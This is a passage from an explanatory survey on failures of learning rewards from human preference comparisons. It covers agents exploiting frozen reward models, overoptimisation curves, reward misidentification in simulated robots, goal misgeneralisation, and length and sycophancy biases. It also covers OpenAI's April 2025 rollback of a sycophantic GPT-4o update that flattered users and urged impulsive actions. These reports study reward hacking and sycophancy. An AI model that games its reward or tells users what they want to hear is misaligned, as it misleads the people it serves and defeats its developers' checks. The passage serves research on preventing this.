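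The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside their reward models, even though having a finished reward model should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. It had found loopholes in the reward model, so its learned return rose while its score in the game collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the rewards these models predicted with the true rewards during play by successfully trained agents. The two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge when the program had supplied the training comparisons. But a reward model that was accurate on the behaviour one agent had ended up with could still be inaccurate on behaviour that a new agent reached.

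The original agents also exploited their reward models at times. Their scores would drop for a while as the learned return rose, especially when the judge's answers were noisy. But once an exploit became common, the judge saw clips of it, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. They plotted the divergence for a single run in each of the three games, so the curves show that it can happen but not how often. The other six games showed no comparable collapse, so freezing a reward model does not always cause one.

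McKinney and colleagues studied what makes such failures more or less severe. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, because it supplies the clips, and the new agent the *relearner*. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they gave every reward model 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips and varied only how much the sampler trained while they collected the comparisons. They trained ten reward models for each amount of sampler training and five relearners on each reward model.

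Samplers that practised for 8 million steps ran better than those that practised for 1 million. Their relearners ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the mix of clips used to train the reward model. A sampler with 8 million steps becomes good early on, so most of its clips show high-reward running, while the clips from a sampler with 1 million steps range more evenly from poor to good. A relearner begins by flailing, and the reward model from the longer run was trained on few clips of flailing or of the stages between flailing and running. This is the opposite of the problem in Pong, where the data contained only beginners' play. The bracket that the derivation dropped may also be involved. The reward model might score good running correctly but give a beginner no usable guidance towards it, in which case the relearner would get stuck below the highest score.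 The experiment does not distinguish this from the relearner exploiting overestimates.

Their gridworld experiment is cleaner because they calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training one. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20 × 20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons did little to constrain the learned reward in the outside room, and some reward networks scored a few outside squares higher than any inside square. Some relearners went to these squares and earned almost no true reward. Others did considerably better than their samplers, so the outcome depended a good deal on luck.

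With an ensemble of five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble made little difference to the samplers. Averaging helps because the five networks make different errors on squares they have not seen. If those errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a spurious score is less likely to exceed the real reward inside. Averaging does not remove an error that all five networks share, such as one caused by learning the same wrong feature.

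The effect of longer practice did not appear in every environment. In a 10 × 10 gridworld with a single rewarded corner, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and training the sampler for longer did not make them significantly worse. This was true even though the learned reward drifted further from the true one, by a standard measure of distance, after about 400,000 steps. The result fits the derivation, in which an error causes regret only if it affects the best policy or the trained one. McKinney and colleagues used simple tasks and answers from a program throughout, and HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of its observations. They say it is unclear whether the failures in Atari have the same cause.

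### Joining recordings at an overestimated step

An agent that learns only from recordings can't visit unseen squares, and a conservative algorithm keeps it close to recorded actions. The agent can still go wrong by joining pieces of different trajectories. Joining is also useful, and it let Shin and colleagues' robot circle a room even though no recorded segment contained a full circle.

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) show the danger with a small example in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts at A or B, passes through C or D, and finishes at E or F. The recordings contain four of the possible routes.

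| Route | Recorded | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–E | Yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A–D–F | Yes | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B–D–E | Yes | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| B–D–F | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A–D–E | No | 3.0 | 4.5 |

In the example, people make four comparisons between recorded routes, and the learned returns agree with all four. But the reward model overestimates the reward for the step from A to D by 0.5 and for the step from D to E by 1. An agent starting at A therefore chooses the unrecorded route A–D–E, with a learned return of 4.5, over A–C–E, with 4.0, and its true return falls from 4 to 3. The three brackets in the formula are 0, −0.5 and 1.5.

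Being cautious about unfamiliar actions does not help here, because both steps of the bad route are in the recordings and only their combination is new. On the recorded routes, the reward model's errors did not change the outcome of any comparison, because they were too small or other errors offset them.

Tu and colleagues address this by first training the policy mainly to imitate recorded trajectories with high returns under the learned reward. They then gradually give more weight to an ordinary value estimate, which lets the policy join parts of different trajectories. At A, a policy that considers only whole recorded routes would choose A–C–E. With comparisons from crowdworkers, the method averaged 82.9 on nine standard robot datasets, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method. With a constant weight, the average was 79.6.

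These averages are only indirect evidence about joining. They come from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and Shin and colleagues found that a policy could do well on some Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets with no informative reward. The small example shows the mechanism clearly, but not how often it causes failures in practice.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a language model can be trained against a reward model before the true reward starts to fall. Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy.

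They tried two ways of optimising. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the average gold score is approximately

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

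reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Roughly, α describes the initial gains and β how fast they wear off. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score rises by 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 responses, and the whole gain is gone by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

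One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose from 10 responses, it picked "A sponge". When it chose from 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average curve closely. When the proxy chose from 30,000 responses, it picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge".

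Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to the shift away from the responses the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve its gold score at a given distance from its starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

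That study used GPT-3-era models and one kind of task, but later work has found the same rise and fall widely. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports it for many environments and reward functions outside language. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that overoptimisation can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

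Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The limit from K holds because a policy that stays near its starting point can't be very selective. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, give no information about others. The policy can at best choose the top one of roughly 2pM known responses, and the expected maximum of N draws from a normal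 distribution grows only like √(2 ln N).

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises the limit by only about 40%. The KL divergence worth allowing also grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons, and a policy that exceeds that divergence risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained once on a fixed set of up to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The experiment therefore firmly establishes slow growth, but not the exact formula. They selected and reweighted responses from the starting policy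 instead of training a new one, and no people took part.

In this model, a policy with an ideal reward model never gets worse as K increases. An ideal reward model gives the average score to every response that the comparisons provide no information about, so none of these responses outscores a known good one. Running out of information therefore only makes the gains level off. The true reward falls only if the reward model also gives high scores to such responses.

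## When the reward model learns the wrong feature

Unfamiliar behaviour can get a high score by chance, but often it gets one because the reward model has learned a feature that merely accompanied the one people preferred in the recordings. If two features always appear together, the comparisons can't show which one people care about, so the reward model may learn the wrong one.

### Two explanations for the same answers

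*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison pairs a clip showing a large red box with a clip showing a small blue box, and people always prefer the clip with the large red box. Suppose the reward model adds *a* points if the box is large and *b* points if it is red. The preferred clip then always scores *a* + *b* points more than the other, so the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on that sum.

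| Points for size (a) | Points for red (b) | Predicted preference for large red over small blue | Predicted preference for large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

All three reward models fit the data equally well, and held-out comparisons of the same boxes could not distinguish them, so the training procedure determines which one is learned. A penalty on large weights favours the model that splits the reward evenly between colour and size, while a network trained on images may learn to use colour because it is easier to detect than size.

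Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated cubes. A reward model trained on images of a picking task ranked 83% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 17% after the researchers swapped the colours. On a pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Models that received exact measurements instead of images were less affected, though their accuracy on picking still fell from 98% to 54%.

Even an imperfect correlation between the two features can make a reward model less accurate on data where that correlation doesn't hold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, took chatbot responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated judges who gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy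 on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so much of this risk is already present in ordinary data.

### Accurate reward models and bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a policy is trained on a reward model that has learned the wrong feature. They call it *reward misidentification* when a reward model predicts held-out comparisons well but produces a policy that performs poorly on the true reward.

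Their main experiment used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce trajectories of widely varying quality. A program with access to the true reward compared every pair among 324 trajectories, giving 52,326 comparisons. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons of other trajectories. They then trained a new policy on the finished reward model. The pipeline was therefore offline and single-pass, with plenty of data and no labeling errors.

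In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

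The last column shows that the fault lay in the reward, because each reward model assigned a higher return to its own bad policy than to the good one. If the policies had turned out badly because reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, the good policy should have had the higher learned return.

The feeding robot's reward model was accurate on test comparisons but had learned the wrong feature. Let d be the distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the absolute distance |d| grows, but the reward model had learned to reward low values of d. When the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, −|d| and −d are both −10, but when it is 10 cm behind, −|d| is still −10 while −d is +10. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where the two formulas agree,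 so the test comparisons rarely exposed the error. The policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. It still succeeded 60% of the time, perhaps because the spoon passed the mouth on the way.

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings, and the model learned a small positive weight for it. The trained policy moved the arm much faster than in any recording, so even with that small weight, spinning scored higher than reaching the target.

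More comparisons did not reliably help. As the dataset grew from 780 comparisons to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 60%. In Reacher it rose only from 4% to 10%, and the true return fell from −13 to −43. In Itch Scratching the success rate stayed near zero.

HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, was an exception. With the two larger datasets, its learned reward rated the expert policy about as high as the policy trained on that reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input. These results average only three training runs per task, but the gaps in the three main tasks are too large for that to matter much.

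### Distractors, noise, size and hidden information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and motor effort, so joint angles and speeds are distractors. Removing all of them from the reward model's input greatly improved the policy, and the policy did worse the more of them remained. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the misused feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

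The next experiments replaced the perfect judge with imperfect ones, such as one who answered wrongly 10% of the time and one who skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Noise often made the policies much worse without lowering the reward models' accuracy on held-out data. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

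Increasing the size of the reward model steadily improved results only on Feeding, the task with the largest dataset. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the behaviour reached during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

Hiding information did the most damage. When the reward model in Feeding could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and the success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the model could observe everything. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, presumably because the true reward still registered every spill. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the set-ups evidently differed, and only the contrast within this test means much.)

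Sometimes the reward model's inputs contain the information it needs, but in a form that is difficult to use. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all of these measurements but never learned to combine them. The policy improved drastically once the researchers added a single input that indicated a successful scratch.

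They also tried penalising the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, using an estimate of KL divergence. The estimate came from a classifier trained to recognise unfamiliar steps, and the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well. In a preliminary test, 50 rounds of new comparisons that included the current policy's behaviour did not fix the problem either.

### Misleading cues in a gridworld

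In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built *Confusing Minigrid*, a benchmark of six small gridworld tasks for which they chose the misleading feature themselves. They built it because standard reinforcement learning benchmarks don't test whether a reward model learns the wrong feature.

In three of the tasks, the agent has to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents in the recordings tend to walk to the goal and stop there, so calm water is a good sign of success. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will also reward an agent for standing still anywhere else. The environment is the same in training and testing.

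The other three tasks have a cue that holds 90% of the time in training and disappears at test. In training, the goal is usually in one place, the right door is usually in the upper wall, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow. In all six tasks, at most 10% of the recordings have low returns, because people rarely collect many failures when failures are expensive. The shortage of failures also removes much of the evidence that could expose a misleading cue.

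Chen and colleagues propose IMPEC as a remedy. It chooses the recordings whose rank would be most informative for the reward model and inserts each one into a single ordered list. If a new recording ranks above the fifth in the list, it also ranks above all later ones, so a few answers yield many comparisons. All of this happens before policy training, so the pipeline is still a single pass. The table gives each method's true return, averaged over five runs, with the same number of questions for every method.

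| Task | Misleading cue | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | Usual place of goal | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Go to door | Usual wall | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| Fetch | Usual colour of key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |

IMPEC's average was higher in every task, but the statistical support is weak. Only one p-value is below 0.05, and six independent tasks would produce at least one value as low as 0.01 by chance about 6% of the time. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.082). The standard method failed in some runs and not in others on the same task, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that it is safe to use.

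Hwang and colleagues get more information from each comparison by asking for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories, and training allows only differences along that direction to explain the preference. With exact measurements and two tasks trained together, this raised accuracy on colour-swapped picking from 60% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Ten times as many comparisons without reasons helped only marginally, as one would expect when every comparison has the same gap. But a program supplied all the reasons, and people's reasons may be vaguer or mistaken.

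### Wrong reward, wrong goal or changed environment

A policy can pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nothing distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

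An agent can also fail when its environment changes, even if both the reward and the learned goal are right. A robot that learned to walk on a dry floor may fall over on ice because its skills don't work there. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability. They consider it less dangerous than goal misgeneralisation, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

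Tien and colleagues' check helps to tell these cases apart. If the learned reward is higher for the bad behaviour than for good behaviour, the reward model is wrong. If it is higher for the good behaviour, the problem is in the policy, and the next step is to check whether the policy still acts competently. The timing also differs, since CoinRun's problem appeared only when the levels changed, whereas the feeding robot failed in the same simulator that had produced its training data.

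The remedies also differ. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, because the correct reward then favoured reaching the coin whenever that conflicted with going right. More varied training levels can't correct a policy like this if the reward itself favours going right. A reward model could easily learn to favour going right if people compared clips only from levels with the coin at the end. The comparisons then need to include clips from levels with the coin elsewhere.

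### Length and agreement in language-model rewards

For language models, the best-known misleading feature is length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in three settings that policies raised their reward largely by writing longer responses. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback had brought.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias towards long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. Each school mathematics question came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a much longer correct answer. An older model favoured long answers, but several of the newer ones penalised them so heavily that they preferred a concise wrong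 answer to a long correct one. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

All five models also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions whose answers a model ranked correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then ranked the user's wrong answer above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

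Researchers reduced the length bias by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates long correct answers from short ones and removing it before the model computed a score. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length alone can push a policy towards other misleading features, most likely agreement and expressed confidence.

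*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces a bias towards agreement to the comparisons themselves, so the bias may not be a case of misidentification. If people tend to prefer responses that confirm a mistaken belief, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reward confirming it, and policy training will then amplify the tendency. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. With a KL penalty of β = 0.25, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e⁴, or about 55, and so agrees 93% of the time.

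Shapira and colleagues measured public reward models on questions where the user held a false belief. On roughly 30–40% of them, responses that endorsed the belief scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement with the false belief more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the response, since that person may hold the false belief. They did not test this, but chatbot companies get this kind of feedback when users rate responses to prompts they wrote themselves.

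### The April 2025 rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In a preliminary assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both explanations come from OpenAI, which published no experiment that separates the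 effects of the changes.

Users rated single responses rather than comparing trajectories, so the case is not direct evidence about Bradley–Terry reward models. It is also not a clear example of a model learning the wrong feature, since many users may have liked the agreeable responses when they rated them. The case most resembles the robot experiments in how the model was tested. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update because those users had responded well.

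## Coverage and pessimism: conditions that come with a proof

A policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons comes with a guarantee under two conditions. The first is *coverage*, which means that the comparisons contain enough information about at least one good policy. The second is *pessimism*, which means valuing each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not imply either condition.

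### Four actions and one unlucky answer

Zhu and colleagues studied reward models that are weighted sums of known features. Write φ(a) for the features of action a and θ for the weights, so that the reward is θ·φ(a). A comparison of actions a and b depends only on the difference φ(a) − φ(b), so it carries information only about the features in which they differ. The matrix

Σ = average of (φ(a) − φ(b))(φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ over the n comparisons

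records how much the compared actions differed in each direction. If e is the error in the fitted weights and d is the number of features, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(eᵀΣe) ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where C depends on the range of the rewards. The fitted weights therefore converge to the true ones in directions that the comparisons cover well. In a direction where the compared actions rarely differ, Σ is close to zero, and the inequality allows a large error however big n is.

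Zhu and colleagues built a problem with four actions to show how this can affect a policy. The true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −2.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −2.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between actions 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first feature. Action 3's true reward is higher by 1, but a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model still prefers action 2 with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If that happens, raising the first weight always makes the data more likely, so the learned weight is limited only by the cap on the size of the weights, which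 stops it at about 1.36. The table shows the learned rewards in this case when n is large.

A policy that takes the highest-scoring action now takes action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because every additional comparison is between actions 1 and 2. For large n, the expected regret is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues use rougher estimates to prove it is at least 0.1. They state this for any n above 1, although one step of the proof assumes n is above 500.

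A large dataset can easily contain, by accident, a feature that rarely differs between the two clips in a pair. That feature's weight then depends on a handful of answers.

### Scoring by the worst case

The pessimistic algorithm starts from the same fitted weights and adds three steps.

1. Fit the weights to the comparisons as usual.
2. Form a *confidence set* of all the weights that are close enough to the fitted ones, as measured by Σ, that the comparisons cannot rule them out.
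3. Score each policy by the lowest reward that any weights in the set give it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

For weighted sums, step 3 has a formula. If x is the policy's average feature vector and f is the radius of the confidence set,

pessimistic score = θ̂·x − f √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where θ̂ stands for the fitted weights. The radius shrinks like 1/√n. For action 4, the square root is almost exactly 1, so the penalty shrinks like 1/√n too. For actions 1 and 2 the square root is about √n, which cancels the shrinking radius, so the penalty never goes away. The last column of the table takes n = 10,001 and, for illustration, f = 4/√n. The penalty is then 0.04 for action 4 and 4 for actions 1 and 2, and the algorithm chooses action 4.

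The result doesn't depend on that radius. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, the lowest reward for action 1 is at most −0.9 and the lowest for action 2 is at most −1, while action 3 always scores 0. The algorithm therefore chooses action 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. Once the penalty on action 4 falls below its estimated reward, the algorithm chooses action 4 and loses nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret in this problem is at most a constant times ln(1/δ)/√n.

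No comparison includes action 4, but the algorithm can still choose it because the comparisons of actions 1 and 2 measured action 4's only feature. Coverage in this sense applies to features, so it can extend to behaviour that nobody has compared.

In general, the regret is at most proportional to f √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is now the average features of the best policy. Features that the best policy doesn't use can stay uncertain. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

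The main limitation is the assumption that the features are known, because a neural network learns its own. Zhu and colleagues also analyse reward functions that are not weighted sums, but there the error bound includes a term that does not disappear as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

### A guarantee for general reward functions

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for known features. They allow any class of reward functions, including neural networks, and the reward can depend on a whole trajectory. The confidence set contains every function in the class that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one does. The algorithm then chooses the policy π that maximises

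the minimum, over all r in the set, of J_r(π) − J_r(reference)

where J_r is the average return under reward function r. The reference is any fixed collection of behaviour, usually the recorded trajectories. The algorithm subtracts its return because comparisons only determine differences between trajectories. Without the subtraction, the minimum could simply go to a reward function that gives every trajectory a low score.

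The *coverage coefficient* measures whether the comparisons are informative about a chosen target policy, which may be the best one. For each reward function r in the class, take two quantities:

- the average amount by which r understates the target's advantage over the reference
- the root-mean-square error of r on the difference between the two trajectories in a compared pair

The coefficient, C, is the largest ratio of the first to the second, or 0 if that ratio is negative. A large C means that some reward function can be nearly right about the compared pairs and badly wrong about the target.

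Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(trained) ≤ C κ √(c ln(𝒩/δ) / N)

Here J is the true average return, N is the number of comparisons, 𝒩 measures the size of the class of reward functions, and c is a constant. For a weighted sum of d features, ln 𝒩 is roughly proportional to d. The factor κ is large when some reward differences are so large that judges nearly always give the same answer, which makes the exact size of those differences hard to estimate. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons, as does keeping it the same when C doubles.

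The proof splits the regret of a trained policy into three differences. If the true reward is in the confidence set, a policy's worst-case value can't be higher than its true value, so the trained policy is never overestimated. The coverage coefficient limits the remaining error, which is how much the target policy is underestimated. The data therefore don't have to cover everything the trained policy might do.

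The robot in the earlier example showed its best behaviour in 1% of the recordings and a strange, harmful behaviour in 0.1%. A policy that always shows the best behaviour does so 1/0.01 = 100 times as often as the recordings do. Zhan and colleagues show that C is at most the square root of the largest such ratio, so here C is at most 10. The rarity of the strange behaviour, which caused the failure with ordinary training, doesn't affect this bound.

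If the target is the reference itself, C is 0, so with high probability the trained policy does at least as well as the reference. This is because copying the reference would give an advantage of exactly 0 under every reward function, so the policy with the best worst-case advantage must have a worst-case advantage of at least 0. The guarantee holds however poorly the data cover better policies.

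The theorem establishes which conditions are sufficient and how the error shrinks, but it doesn't help decide how many comparisons to collect, because the number in its bound grows with κ². Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ = 2 + e^R + e^−R, where R is the largest possible difference in return, so κ is about 150 for R = 5 and about 22,000 for R = 10.

### Why whole trajectories have to be covered

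In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the agent sees a reward at each step, the data only needs to cover the target policy one step at a time. Comparisons of whole trajectories require stronger coverage. Suppose the recordings choose left or right by a coin flip at each of 10 steps, and the target policy always goes left. At each step, the target goes left twice as often as the recordings, a ratio of 2. But only one recorded trajectory in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 goes left every time, so the ratio for the whole trajectory is 1,024.

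That ratio gives a coverage coefficient C of at most 32, and C is close to 32 if the reward can be any function of the trajectory. C can be far smaller if the reward has a simple structure. In the coin-flip example, C is √5, or about 2.2, if the return is a sum of step rewards that each depend only on the step and the action. The number of comparisons needed grows with C², which is then 5 instead of about 1,000.

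However, adding up step rewards is not enough by itself. It doesn't help in a case that Zhan and colleagues construct, where only the last two actions matter and the recordings contain just two combinations of them, equally often.

| Last two actions | Share of recordings | Return if each left earns 1 | Return if each right earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
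| Left, left | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the recorded actions at each step, so the per-step ratio is only 2. But all the recorded trajectories have a return of 1 under both reward functions, so no number of comparisons can show which is true. For any policy, the regrets under the two reward functions add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. The coin flips avoided this problem because they also produced trajectories with different numbers of lefts.

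Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs only per-step coverage if judges compare single actions by the best return still possible after each one. The guarantee also requires that the best action is usually better than the others by a clear margin, and that one of the two actions in each comparison comes from the full range of possible actions. But judges must then foresee the consequences of each action, which comparing whole trajectories was supposed to avoid.

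### What the proofs assume

The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues for trajectories rests on four main assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The class of reward functions contains the true reward | The lowest value in the confidence set may still be too high |
| Judges answer as the choice model predicts | More comparisons shrink the set around the wrong reward |
| The comparisons cover the target policy | The bound for that target becomes infinite |
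| The environment keeps responding in the same way | The returns in the bound no longer describe what the policy does |

The first assumption failed for the feeding robot whose reward model could not observe the food. No function of the model's inputs could detect every spill, so the true reward was outside any function class the model could have used. Pessimism about the functions inside the class would not have fixed this.

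Pessimism also does not protect against judges who compare something other than total reward or who disagree about what they want, because the confidence set accounts only for random noise in their answers.

Poor coverage does the least harm. The learned policy is then no longer guaranteed to match the best policy, but it is still guaranteed to do no worse than the reference, as long as the other assumptions hold.

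Zhan and colleagues also give a version of the algorithm that does not need to know the environment's dynamics. It estimates them from the recordings, forms another confidence set around the estimate, and plans for the worst combination of reward and dynamics. This adds a term to the bound that grows with the length of the task and also shrinks like 1/√N. The bound still assumes that the environment stays the same. If a floor becomes icy after training, the recordings came from a different environment, and either confidence set may not contain the truth.

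### Turning the theory into algorithms

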